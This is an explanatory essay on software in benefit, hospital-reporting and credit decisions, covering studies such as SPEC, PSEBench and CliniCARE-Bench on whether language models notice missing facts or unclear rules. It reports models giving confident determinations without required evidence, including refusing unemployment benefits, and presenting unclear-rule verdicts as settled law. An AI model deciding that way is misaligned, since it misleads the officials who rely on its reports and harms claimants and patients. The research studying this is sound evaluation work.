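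Clinicians are unlikely to use their right to disagree if doing so hurts their careers. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. A law could forbid insurers from rewarding clinicians for speed or for the number of refusals, and could let clinicians approve requests without a manager's consent. WISeR's clinicians work for companies that earn more when Medicare pays for less. CMS could remove that pressure by paying a flat fee per review. California requires each refusal letter to a doctor to give the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which makes refusals more personal.

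Finally, somebody has to measure whether clinicians catch the software's mistakes. An insurer could mix real files with test files in which the software's proposed refusal is known to be wrong, and count how many of those refusals the clinicians overturn. If they caught 30 of 60, the insurer would know that its clinicians miss between about 37 and 63 per cent of such errors. This would distinguish the three insurers in the table, which the overturn rate can't do. Test files may be easier or harder than real ones, so an independent clinician should also review a random sample of signed refusals. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically and open the software to inspection, but it doesn't require either check on the clinicians.

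Even a careful clinician with plenty of time could do little for the woman whose physiotherapy notes are missing. The file doesn't show whether she had the treatment, so a refusal would be unwarranted even if a doctor signed it. The law would also have to make someone at the insurer responsible for contacting the physiotherapist, and set a deadline for the insurer to decide with whatever evidence it can get, including the woman's own account.

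## Unemployment claims in Colorado: language models tested with facts withheld

Before a US state can pay an unemployment claim, it has to find out why the claimant's job ended. The file often doesn't contain the answer. Afane and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department to test whether language models detect when this information is missing, and found that the models usually decided the claim anyway.

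### Why the job ended

Under section 8-73-108 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, unemployment insurance is for people who are out of work through no fault of their own. A worker laid off for lack of work gets a full award, while one fired for gross misconduct is disqualified for 26 weeks. A worker who quit for one of many listed reasons, such as hazardous conditions or an unreasonable pay cut, can still get a full award.

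*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Colorado's adjudicators, the officials who decide these claims, establish why a job ended. The worker gives her account, and the employer receives a form asking for its version. An undisputed layoff may need nothing more. But if a worker mentions in passing that she worried about staffing and safety, the adjudicator has to find out what she meant before deciding whether the law covers it. He writes questions, waits for replies and may have to write again, which can take weeks.

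Looking up the law seems to cause much less of the delay. Ohio used AI to produce a simpler version of its manual for adjudicators. StateTech (2026) reports that staff research time fell by about 30 per cent, but the agency expects to process claims only about 5 per cent faster.

Colorado law does settle some cases in which a party stays silent. If the state asks an employer why it dismissed a worker, and the employer tells neither the state nor the worker, the worker gets a full award. Section 8-73-107 of the Colorado Revised Statutes requires the worker to supply the information the state needs, unless she has good cause not to. An award under the dismissal rule, unlike Michigan's fraud findings, is not a finding about what happened. Software could apply that rule without a person if the file recorded that the state had asked the employer.

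### The cost of another question

Federal standards require states to be thorough and quick. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an agency to obtain sufficient facts "promptly and prior to a determination". Under the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI PERFORMS Core Measures*, as they stood in 2020, a state should settle at least 80 per cent of questions, such as why a job ended, within 21 days of detecting them. It should also make 87 per cent of first payments within 14 days of the end of the first week that counts for benefit if it requires a waiting week, or within 21 days if it doesn't.

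If the worker and employer have a week to answer each set of questions, three rounds use up the 21 days before anyone has read the last reply. A state can decide one issue in five late and still meet the standard. This leaves some room for difficult claims, but the individual worker has no deadline by which the state must answer her, and by default she receives no benefits while she waits.

An adjudicator who refuses a claim to save a week, instead of asking another question, can delay an eligible worker's benefits by a month or more, and the worker will get the money only if she appeals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, states are expected to decide 60 per cent of first appeals within 30 days and 80 per cent within 45. People also make this kind of mistake without AI. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' rights group NELP, reports that between 9 and 19 per cent of denials over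 the past ten years were improper.

Fact-finding coped badly with the surge in claims during the pandemic. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that claims reached as much as 33 times their normal volume. One state estimated that it needed at least three times as many staff, but its workforce grew by 42 per cent. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month. Automation was attractive, but federal rules reserve benefit decisions for "merit staff", civil servants whom the rules are meant to insulate from politics. Other rules tell states to outsource technology, and between the two, states don't know how much of a decision they may leave to software.

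### Programs that stopped at a blank

The early legal expert systems stopped when the field for a required fact was blank. They worked well for numerical tests, such as whether a claimant had worked for twenty weeks, but badly for standards such as "good cause" or "reasonable efforts", because nobody could list in advance every set of facts that would meet them. Afane and colleagues cite Kevin Ashley's finding that the programs also couldn't represent uncertainty or revise a conclusion when the facts changed.

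Experts had to revise their hand-written translations of the law whenever the legislature amended it. Colorado's code on labour and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words, according to Magesh and colleagues. A language model can read that text directly, so nobody has to translate it. But missing information doesn't force the model to stop, and it can write a fluent decision even when the facts don't support one.

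### 250 questions

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado's unemployment law, drawing on the state's guide and training materials for its adjudicators. Most concern a worker who quit, a dismissal for misconduct or a claimant's availability for work, and some ask directly what the law provides. In 139 of the questions, or 56 per cent, the researchers withheld one to four facts that the decision depended on, so the right answer was "inconclusive".

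The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT 5.2 and NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions about uploaded documents. Every system received the same statutes, regulations and official guidance through retrieval-augmented generation, a method that finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The table shows the share of correct answers with a plain prompt and with stricter instructions.

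| System | Complete cases, plain prompt | Undecidable cases, plain prompt | Complete cases, strict instructions | Undecidable cases, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 8% | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 15% | 88% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | 8% | not tested | not tested |

With the plain prompt, the four systems averaged 15 per cent on the undecidable cases. They did worst when a file was nearly complete. Sonnet and NotebookLM deferred in only 7 per cent of cases with one fact missing, while GPT 5.2 deferred in 70 per cent of cases with four missing.

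In one example, an employer dismissed a worker for using a non-prescribed drug at work. The statute sets five requirements for such a case. The models reached the right decision when they had facts for all five, but they still gave a decision when the facts for one were withheld.

Many of the unwarranted determinations would have hurt the worker. Sonnet refused benefits in 94 of the 139 undecidable cases, although none of those files contained a disqualifying fact.

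The wording of the plain prompt partly explains this result. It asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and didn't mention that the answer could be inconclusive. A busy official might well prompt a model the same way, so the 15 per cent figure is a useful warning about casual use. It is weaker evidence that the models couldn't detect missing facts, because all three models given stricter instructions detected many more of them.

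### What stricter instructions cost

The stricter prompt told the models to answer "inconclusive" and specify what they needed when critical information was missing, and not to assume unstated facts. It also told them to check every statutory requirement and deadline. To stop them from asking about routine points, it let them assume that the claimant was available for work and met the wage requirements unless the file indicated otherwise.

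With the strict prompt, GPT 5.2 deferred correctly in 90 per cent of undecidable cases, up from 30, but its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85 to 68 per cent as it began escalating too many of them. The strict prompt gives more correct answers overall when more than about 22 per cent of cases are undecidable, because accuracy rises 60 points on those cases and falls 17 on the rest.

Afane and colleagues call this the determination–deferral trade-off. Their evidence comes mostly from GPT 5.2. Gemini lost only two points on complete cases, which could be chance, and Sonnet improved on both complete and incomplete cases.

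With GPT 5.2, however, better accuracy on undecidable cases kept coming with worse accuracy on complete ones. The researchers tried five established prompting techniques, then added an explicit instruction to look for missing information. With "tree of thoughts", in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, the added instruction raised accuracy on undecidable cases from 64 to 96 per cent but lowered it on complete cases from 81 to 53 per cent. A gain of 32 points and a loss of 28 suggest that the instruction mainly made the model more reluctant to decide any case, and did less to help it spot missing facts.

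### A pay cut, step by step

The researchers designed Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists (SPEC) to give a language model something like the expert systems' blank fields. SPEC runs Sonnet 4.5 several times on each case and gives each run the results of the earlier ones.

In one of the paper's cases, a worker quit on 15 May, within a week of an hourly pay cut from $35 to $25. The employer said the cut was permanent and due to budget constraints. The usual local rate for the job was $32 to $38. Applying SPEC's instructions to this case by hand would go roughly as follows.

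A retrieval step first copies the relevant passages word for word from the law and the adjudicators' guide, and a planning step writes instructions suited to the question. The first of three agents, each a separate run of the model, then turns the passages into a checklist without judging the case. The worker must show that the pay cut was unreasonable and that she objected and didn't accept the new terms. The statute also lists factors that the state "shall consider", such as whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only hers.

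The second agent compares each item with the stated facts and marks it as satisfied or unaddressed. It has to quote the passage that satisfies an item, and it marks an item as unaddressed if the information is incomplete.

| Item on the checklist | What the file contains | Likely mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pay fell | $35 to $25 an hour | Satisfied |
| Worker objected and rejected the new terms | She quit within a week, but the file mentions no objection | Unaddressed |
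| Employer cut pay for others in the same job | Nothing | Unaddressed |
| Other workers agreed to the cut | Nothing | Unaddressed |
| Employer's financial condition | "Budget constraints", with no details | Unaddressed |
| Economic conditions in the state | Nothing | Unaddressed |

The third agent, a supervisor, rechecks the satisfied items. For each unaddressed item, it assesses whether the stated facts support a reasonable inference and whether the answer could change the outcome. For example, it might infer from the worker's quick departure that she rejected the new terms, but it couldn't infer from "budget constraints" whether the employer had cut anyone else's pay.

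SPEC's instructions treat missing information about a factor as a gap if the statute requires the state to consider that factor, so SPEC would probably answer "inconclusive" and list what to find out. The adjudicator could ask the employer about its finances and the other workers in a single message, and look up economic conditions himself. If no critical gap remained, SPEC would decide the claim.

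The state has to consider the listed factors even if they don't change the decision, so an adjudicator who skipped them would risk a statutory error. One could still reasonably argue that sending this case to a human is over-escalation. The 29 per cent pay cut left the worker $7 an hour below the bottom of the local range, which might be unreasonable whatever her colleagues accepted. If so, the missing answers would matter no more than a blank disposition on a record that qualifies for sealing either way. A checklist can show that a factor is missing, but someone still has to judge how much it matters.

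### Which parts of SPEC help

SPEC answered 89 per cent of the complete cases and 89 per cent of the undecidable ones correctly. Since it runs on Sonnet, the fairest comparison is with Sonnet under the strict instructions, which scored 90 per cent on complete cases and 44 per cent on undecidable ones. The procedure therefore doubled correct deferrals and lowered accuracy on complete cases by about one point. Because the samples are small, each of SPEC's scores has a margin of error of five or six points.

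The researchers also removed parts of the procedure to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Complete cases | Undecidable cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPEC | 89% | 89% |
| Fixed prompts instead of ones written for each question | 86% | 83% |
| One agent does all three jobs | 83% | 75% |
| One agent lists requirements and checks facts, with a separate supervisor | 85% | 73% |
| One agent checks facts and supervises | 85% | 70% |

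The results suggest that three separate stages work better than fewer. They are only weak evidence for Afane and colleagues' conclusion that the supervisor contributes most, which rests on the fact that merging it with the fact-checker caused the largest drop. The single-agent version has no separate supervisor either, yet it scored five points higher than the merged version on undecidable cases, though that difference could be chance.

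Even the single agent found far more gaps than Sonnet did with strict instructions alone. An office that couldn't afford several runs per claim might get much of the benefit from one run that has to work through a checklist.

The choice of model also matters. When the researchers ran SPEC on other models, Gemini 3 was still more likely to decide and GPT 5.2 more likely to defer.

### A thousand claims

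How much work each approach would save depends on how many claims can't be decided when they arrive. In a trial by Magesh and colleagues, Colorado adjudicators wanted more information in 87 per cent of the claims they saw. That figure is probably too high for the whole caseload, because the trial covered only workers who had quit and left out simple layoffs. The adjudicators may also have asked some unnecessary questions.

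The table therefore uses two shares, 50 and 87 per cent. Its figures rest on the assumptions that the accuracy figures would hold for real claims, that every mistake on a complete claim is a needless escalation, and that a human reviewer never decides without a required fact. With the plain prompt, however, most mistakes on complete claims were probably wrong answers, which would be worse than needless escalations.

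| Approach, per 1,000 claims | Unwarranted determinations, 50% undecidable | Needless escalations, 50% undecidable | Unwarranted determinations, 87% undecidable | Needless escalations, 87% undecidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, plain prompt | 350 | 75 | 609 | 20 |
| GPT 5.2, strict instructions | 50 | 160 | 87 | 42 |
| Sonnet 4.5, strict instructions | 280 | 50 | 487 | 13 |
| SPEC | 55 | 55 | 96 | 14 |
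| A person reviews every claim | 0 | 500 | 0 | 130 |

Afane and colleagues suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be even greater in a real office, given the 87 per cent figure. That is true against the plain prompts, but SPEC's lead in overall accuracy over GPT 5.2 with strict instructions would shrink from nine points in the test to about two, because GPT 5.2 is weak on complete claims and a real office would get few of them.

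At that share, SPEC would make 28 fewer needless escalations than GPT 5.2 but about nine more unwarranted determinations. GPT 5.2 would be the better choice if an unwarranted determination is more than about three times as harmful as a needless escalation. But the estimate of nine is based on a one-point difference in accuracy, which the test is far too small to establish.

Neither would be safe to use unsupervised on such a caseload. SPEC would decide about 211 of the 1,000 claims itself, and it would make 96 of those decisions, or 45 per cent, without a required fact. Some of the 96 would be right by luck. If only a fifth of claims were undecidable, it would make about 3 per cent of its decisions without a required fact. A system that scores 89 per cent can therefore be fairly reliable or very unreliable, depending on the files it receives.

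An office with mostly incomplete files could still use SPEC to prepare them for an adjudicator, who would make every decision but start with a list of what the file lacks. An accurate list would save the adjudicator some reading. If SPEC wrongly reported no gaps, the mistake would do less harm than it would if the decision were automatic, provided the adjudicator checked the report.

### What the test leaves out

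The researchers made their undecidable cases by removing facts from complete ones, so each gap is clearly defined. Real files are often less clear. A worker may say that her manager threatened her while the manager denies it, or an employer may write only "poor attitude". Under SPEC's instructions, conflicting accounts count as gaps, but Afane and colleagues acknowledge that only real case files would show how well SPEC handles ambiguity.

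The scores also measure whether a system answered "inconclusive", but not whether it asked for the right fact. A system that deferred because it misidentified the missing fact would get full marks, then send the worker a useless question and delay her by another week. The paper cites QuestBench, a test on logic and mathematics problems, in which models chose the right clarifying question only 40 to 50 per cent of the time, even when they could solve the complete version of the problem.

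The same team wrote the questions and designed SPEC, so an independent test would be valuable, but none seems to have appeared yet. The team has released its questions and code but can't publish Colorado's guides, so the work is hard to repeat exactly. Newer models may also behave differently, though the large test by Lei and colleagues gives no reason to assume they defer more reliably.

Nobody has measured how much adjudicators' time SPEC would save. The trial by Magesh and colleagues, from the same Stanford laboratory, measured the time saved by a different tool, which suggests topics and drafts questions for the worker or employer. Eight adjudicators worked on about 200 past claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it. They spent most of the time it saved on editing its drafts, so the average saving was only four seconds per questionnaire, a difference that could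 easily be chance. The average number of questions rose from 3.8 to 4.3, and reviewers who didn't know which drafts involved AI showed no clear preference.

All eight adjudicators nevertheless rated the tool as useful. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, by Arnold Ventures, a funder of the project, presents the tool as speeding up decisions. The trial neither supports that claim nor rules it out. Because the claims were old, nobody sent the questions, so the researchers couldn't see whether better questions would have avoided a second round.

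A comparison with past practice would have made the tool look much better. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to Colorado's original questions by 54 per cent to 31. But they also preferred what the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to those questions, by 56 per cent to 26. The adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, or may have taken more care because they had no backlog and knew they were being watched.

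Magesh and colleagues suggest using such a model to request missing facts while the worker is still filling in the application form. New Hampshire has been working on an adjudication assistant that, according to Afane and colleagues, collects more complete information at the start of a claim. It was still under development when Route Fifty published *New Hampshire’s benefits program embraces AI amid modernization push* (2025). Answering a needless question at that stage takes the worker a minute or two, whereas the same question from an adjudicator could mean a week's wait.

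## Hospital incidents and credit checks: agents that look for the missing fact first

When a case is missing a fact that a database holds, software can query the database instead of guessing or escalating immediately. It can then decide the case if the answer is sufficient and escalate only what remains unresolved. Colorado's adjudicators already work this way, but they rely on workers and employers, who may take a week to answer each set of questions, while a query to a hospital's record system can take seconds.

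### When a query is worth its cost

A query is useful only if the answer could change the decision. To decide whether the driver can have her licence back, the office needs the end date of her suspension but not her current address. The exception is a fact that a statute requires the office to consider, such as the employer's finances in Colorado's pay-cut cases.

The query also has to cost less than sending the case straight to a person. Let c_q be the cost of a query, a the chance that the source answers, and e the chance that the software decides wrongly after getting an answer. If the source doesn't answer, a reviewer who makes no mistakes takes the case at cost c_l. Querying first then costs c_q + a × e × c_w + (1 − a) × c_l on average, where c_w is again the cost of a wrong decision. That is cheaper than escalating immediately when

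c_q < a × (c_l − e × c_w).

For the driver, a review that included getting the date from the court cost $55, and a wrong grant cost $2,000. Suppose a query to the court's database costs $1 and gets an answer 80 per cent of the time, and a decision based on that answer has a 1 per cent chance of being a wrong grant. Querying first then costs $28 on average, about half the cost of escalating every such case. The $28 includes $1 for the query, $16 in expected losses from wrong grants and $11 for reviewing cases where the query gets no answer.

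However, the source has to be accurate. If the chance of error after an answer were 3 per cent, the expected cost of errors would be $60 per answered query, more than the $55 review it replaced. The office would then do better to escalate at once, even if queries were free.

### Test cases built from a statute

Minnesota requires hospitals and licensed surgical centres to report 29 kinds of serious event, such as certain medication errors, to the state within 15 working days of discovery. They must then analyse the cause and file a plan to correct it. Patient safety experts read incoming incident reports every day to decide which events qualify. If an event is one of the 29 and nobody decides in time, the hospital violates the statute.

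In *PSEBench*, Han, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this sorting. A model first copied, word for word, the passages of the statute and state guidance that are relevant to each kind of event. It then drafted "clause cards", which people checked and corrected. Each card describes one legal situation and lists the conditions that decide whether an event is reportable, the facts that establish each condition, the legal basis and the correct verdict.

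To turn a card into a test case, GPT-5.2 borrowed the setting and style of a real incident report from Japan, invented facts to fit the card, and wrote them up as a nurse or doctor might. In a separate step, the model extracted the facts from the text without seeing the verdict. If they didn't match the original facts, it rewrote the text, and the researchers dropped any case that failed three times.

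| Kind of case | Number | What the incident report contains | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 3,455 | Every fact the decision needs | Decide |
| Missing facts | 1,362 | Too few facts to rule out either verdict | Ask, then decide |
| Unclear rule | 257 | Every fact, but the law and guidance are silent or contradictory | Escalate |

Software that couldn't ask questions would have to escalate both the incomplete and the unclear cases, which make up 32 per cent of the 5,074. A perfect agent that could ask would escalate only the 257 unclear ones, or 5 per cent. The researchers chose this mix of cases, so the reduction in escalations at a real hospital might be larger or smaller.

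The agent questions a simulated record system, which is another copy of GPT-5.2 with a list of the facts in the case. The system answers one specific question at a time, refuses vague ones, and replies "unknown" if the fact isn't on its list. The agent has at most ten turns, and on each one it chooses whether to ask a question or give a verdict.

Two patient safety experts reviewed 90 of the cases together. They agreed with the verdict in 28 of 30 complete cases, and agreed that 29 of 30 incomplete cases and all 30 unclear ones were undecidable as written. Seeing the assigned label before judging it probably made them more likely to agree. Even with perfect agreement on the 30 unclear cases, as many as one in ten labels in that group could be wrong.

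### A cardiac arrest after a routine dose

In one of the incomplete reports, a patient on a hospital ward receives 12.5 milligrams of promethazine, an anti-nausea medicine, into a vein before a scan or similar test. About ten minutes later the patient has no pulse. Staff restart the heart, and the patient spends 72 hours in intensive care on a ventilator. The patient had no other new drug or procedure between the dose and the collapse, and the doctors think the medicine probably contributed.

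Minnesota's medication clause covers death or serious injury associated with a medication error. More than 48 hours of intensive care counts as a serious injury, and the doctors believe the injury is linked to the drug. According to the state's guidance, giving a medicine to a patient with a known serious contraindication is an error, but a reaction that nobody could reasonably have anticipated is not. Nothing in the report shows whether anyone knew of a risk beforehand, so the event may or may not be reportable.

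Han and colleagues don't print any model's exchange for this case, but the withheld fact and the record system's rules show roughly how one should go. The system would reject a question such as "Is there anything else I should know about this patient?" as too vague. The agent could instead ask whether, before the dose, the patient's records documented an allergy, contraindication or drug interaction involving promethazine.

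The record system would show that they did. A heart tracing two weeks earlier had shown a marked abnormality that makes promethazine dangerous, and the ordering software had displayed a warning. The agent should then answer "reportable" and cite the medication clause. That one question would settle the case without a safety expert having to search the patient's chart.

### High accuracy with few unclear cases recognised

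GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 90.2 per cent of all cases, and the newer GPT-5.5 in 94.6 per cent. The gap is much wider on cases where the rule itself is unclear, which the researchers score with a measure called F1. It combines precision P, the share of cases the model called unclear that really were, with recall R, the share of all the unclear cases that it found:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. GPT-5 called about 56 cases unclear and was right about 20 of them, so its precision was 35.7 per cent. There were 257 unclear cases, so its recall was 7.8 per cent and its F1 was 12.8. GPT-5.5 found 171 of the 257 with one false alarm, for an F1 of 79.7.

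Overall accuracy hides this difference because only one case in twenty is unclear, so a model that never recognised an unclear rule could still score 95 per cent. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for seven of the 15 models tested, and how often each asked no questions about an incomplete report.

| Model | Complete | Missing facts | Unclear rule | Asked nothing when facts were missing |
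|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 67% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 92% | 65% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 90% | 57% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 89% | 8% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 68% | 6% | 77% |
| MedGemma (27B) | 60% | 38% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 44% | 29% | 14% |

GPT-5 asked about nearly three-quarters of the incomplete reports but recognised only one unclear rule in thirteen. Noticing missing facts and noticing unclear rules seem to be separate skills, so an office that tests its software only on incomplete reports won't learn whether it can recognise unclear rules. The 257 unclear-rule cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all come from just 11 clause cards. A model that misunderstood three or four of those cards could lose about a third of its marks.

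The accuracy scores for incomplete cases also somewhat overstate the models' performance, because they count unwarranted determinations that happened to be right as successes. GPT-5.5 was right in 91.9 per cent of incomplete cases but asked nothing in 16.0 per cent, so in at least 7.9 per cent it reached the right verdict without looking for the missing fact. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives at least 45 per cent.

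Asking more questions didn't guarantee better ones. Llama-3.1-8B asked four or more questions in 60 per cent of the incomplete cases, yet recovered only about a quarter of the withheld facts in the cases where it asked. GPT-5.5 averaged one question per incomplete case and recovered 68 per cent. It also asked questions in roughly 280 of the 3,712 cases with no missing fact, but a needless query to a record system takes much less effort than a needless escalation.

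The three models with special medical training almost never asked anything. Han and colleagues suggest this is because the training rewards confident answers to single questions. The test can't confirm that explanation, but the result is a good reason not to use medical knowledge as the basis for choosing a model for this work.

### When the records don't contain the answer

The simulated record system in PSEBench holds the facts the researchers withheld, so an agent that asks a good question can always get the missing fact. Real records are less complete. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 cases from real hospital records. The systems had to search a patient's laboratory results, notes and prescriptions themselves, then answer a question about the patient's care.

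*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) allows two answers besides yes and no. A system should answer "lack of data" if the record doesn't reliably establish the necessary evidence, and "medically ambiguous" if the evidence is there but supports more than one reasonable reading. PSEBench has no equivalent of "lack of data", because its models should answer "uncertain" only when the law leaves the question open.

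One patient had cirrhosis, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, and sudden confusion. The question was whether doctors had found what triggered the confusion. An infection in the fluid was the most dangerous possibility, and only a sample could rule it out. Nobody took one before the hospital stay ended, so no query could find a result.

Thirteen of the 16 systems nevertheless gave a firm answer. Seven ruled out infection because blood tests, urine tests and a chest X-ray had found no sign of it, but none of those tests examines the fluid. The systems had searched thoroughly, then treated the closest evidence they found as if it were the missing fact. Australia's welfare department did much the same when it used annual income in place of fortnightly pay.

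Across the whole test, the systems gave firm answers in 21.3 to 55.3 per cent of the cases where they should have declined. They declined needlessly in only 7.3 to 16.5 per cent. The answer key came from three AI systems whose combined verdicts matched clinicians' in 91 per cent of the cases used to check them, so small differences between the tested systems mean little. But all 16 systems erred towards answering, and that pattern is harder to dismiss.

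When Chatrath and colleagues ran systems three times on the same cases, the systems mostly repeated their wrong answers. An office that runs the software several times and escalates only the cases where the answers differ would therefore miss most of these mistakes. More reasoning effort changed accuracy by less than a point. The researchers did find it useful to log each search, because the log shows whether a system looked for the evidence its answer needed. When they stopped counting correct answers reached through prohibited shortcuts, every system's score fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points.

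### Silent decisions in credit checks

Suppose a company applies for a loan, and the registry that lists its owners doesn't respond. The lender can't tell whether somebody on a sanctions list owns the company. If the lender's software clears the application anyway, the result looks the same as a clearance based on a full check.

*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) uses the term "silent decision" for a case that software decides without the evidence it needs, and measures these decisions with a benchmark called CACE-Bench. The main run simulates 23,000 credit cases in seven Latin American jurisdictions. Each case needs several kinds of evidence, and the software requests each kind from a chain of data providers, any of which may fail to respond. The software should escalate a case if the sources needed for the compliance decision don't all respond. The silent-decision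 rate is the share of these cases that it decides anyway.

Of all cases, 3,582 (15.6 per cent) were undecidable. Software that ignored whether providers had answered still decided 55.1 per cent of them. Adding a layer that checks the first result and tries to repair it cut that rate to 6.5 per cent. Wrongly flagged cases fell from 22.5 to 5.0 per cent, and missed flags fell from 15.3 to 3.5 per cent.

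Akhtyamov simulated this layer rather than building it, so these figures don't show that it works. The simulation gave the layer an 85 per cent chance of detecting each error and a 92 per cent chance of correcting each error it detected. Together, those assumptions remove 78 per cent of errors, almost exactly the fall in wrong flags and missed flags. If the layer detected only half of the errors, wrong flags would fall to about 12 per cent instead of 5. The silent-decision rate fell by 88 per cent, and the description of the layer doesn't explain why it fell further than the other two.

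The data are synthetic, the run involved no language model, and the paper is not yet peer-reviewed. It also doesn't report how many cases the software escalated or what that cost. If the software escalated every undecidable case that it didn't decide, it would have escalated about 1,610 of them without the layer and 3,350 with it. At $40 a review, the extra 1,740 would cost about $70,000, plus the cost of reviewing any cases it escalated needlessly.

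The silent-decision rate is more useful as a measure than the result itself because an office can calculate it without finding out the right answer in a sample of cases, which it must do to calculate accuracy. The office only needs a list of the sources each decision requires and a log of which ones responded. In the first month, Michigan could have counted the fraud findings it made without a reply to the questionnaire, long before judges began reversing them. The rate can't replace an audit because it doesn't detect wrong information from a source that did respond.

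### What more questions can't fix

A source may give a wrong answer with no sign of error. If the promethazine patient's chart contained another patient's contraindication, the agent would report the event with a citation and a clear explanation. The record system in PSEBench never returns wrong answers, so the test provides no evidence about how models would handle them. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't test whether an agent can navigate a real, disorganised record system.

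When the office has a deadline, an agent waiting on a slow source has to escalate while the human still has time to decide. If the deadline is the fifteenth working day and a hospital's safety expert needs three working days to interview staff and reach a decision, the agent has to stop sending reminders and escalate by the twelfth, even if the source hasn't answered.

The law bars the agent from some sources, as it often does with juvenile records in gun checks. A closed source is more dangerous if it looks like an empty one. An agent without permission to read a patient's psychiatric notes may search, find nothing and conclude that the patient has no psychiatric history. The system therefore needs to record "no such entry" and "no access" as different answers, because only "no such entry" is evidence about the patient.

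An agent cannot settle a case by looking up more facts if the rule itself is unclear. Minnesota's medication clause excludes reasonable differences in clinical judgement about the choice of drug and dose. Suppose a hospital reviews a fatal dose, and two groups of specialists formally disagree about whether it was reasonable. The agent could retrieve the patient's entire chart and still be unable to tell whether the law counts that disagreement as a reasonable difference.

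The state's health department would have to rule on that. Since the 257 unclear cases come from 11 situations, 11 rulings could settle them all. Until it rules, a hospital might reasonably decide to report every unclear event, because an unnecessary report takes staff time, while failing to file a required one may break the law.

Most of the models already followed that policy in effect. GPT-5 called 72 per cent of the unclear cases reportable, and even GPT-5.5 did so for 32 per cent. But they presented these verdicts as what the law required, so a hospital using them wouldn't know which of its reports rested on an unclear rule, or which questions to send to the health department.
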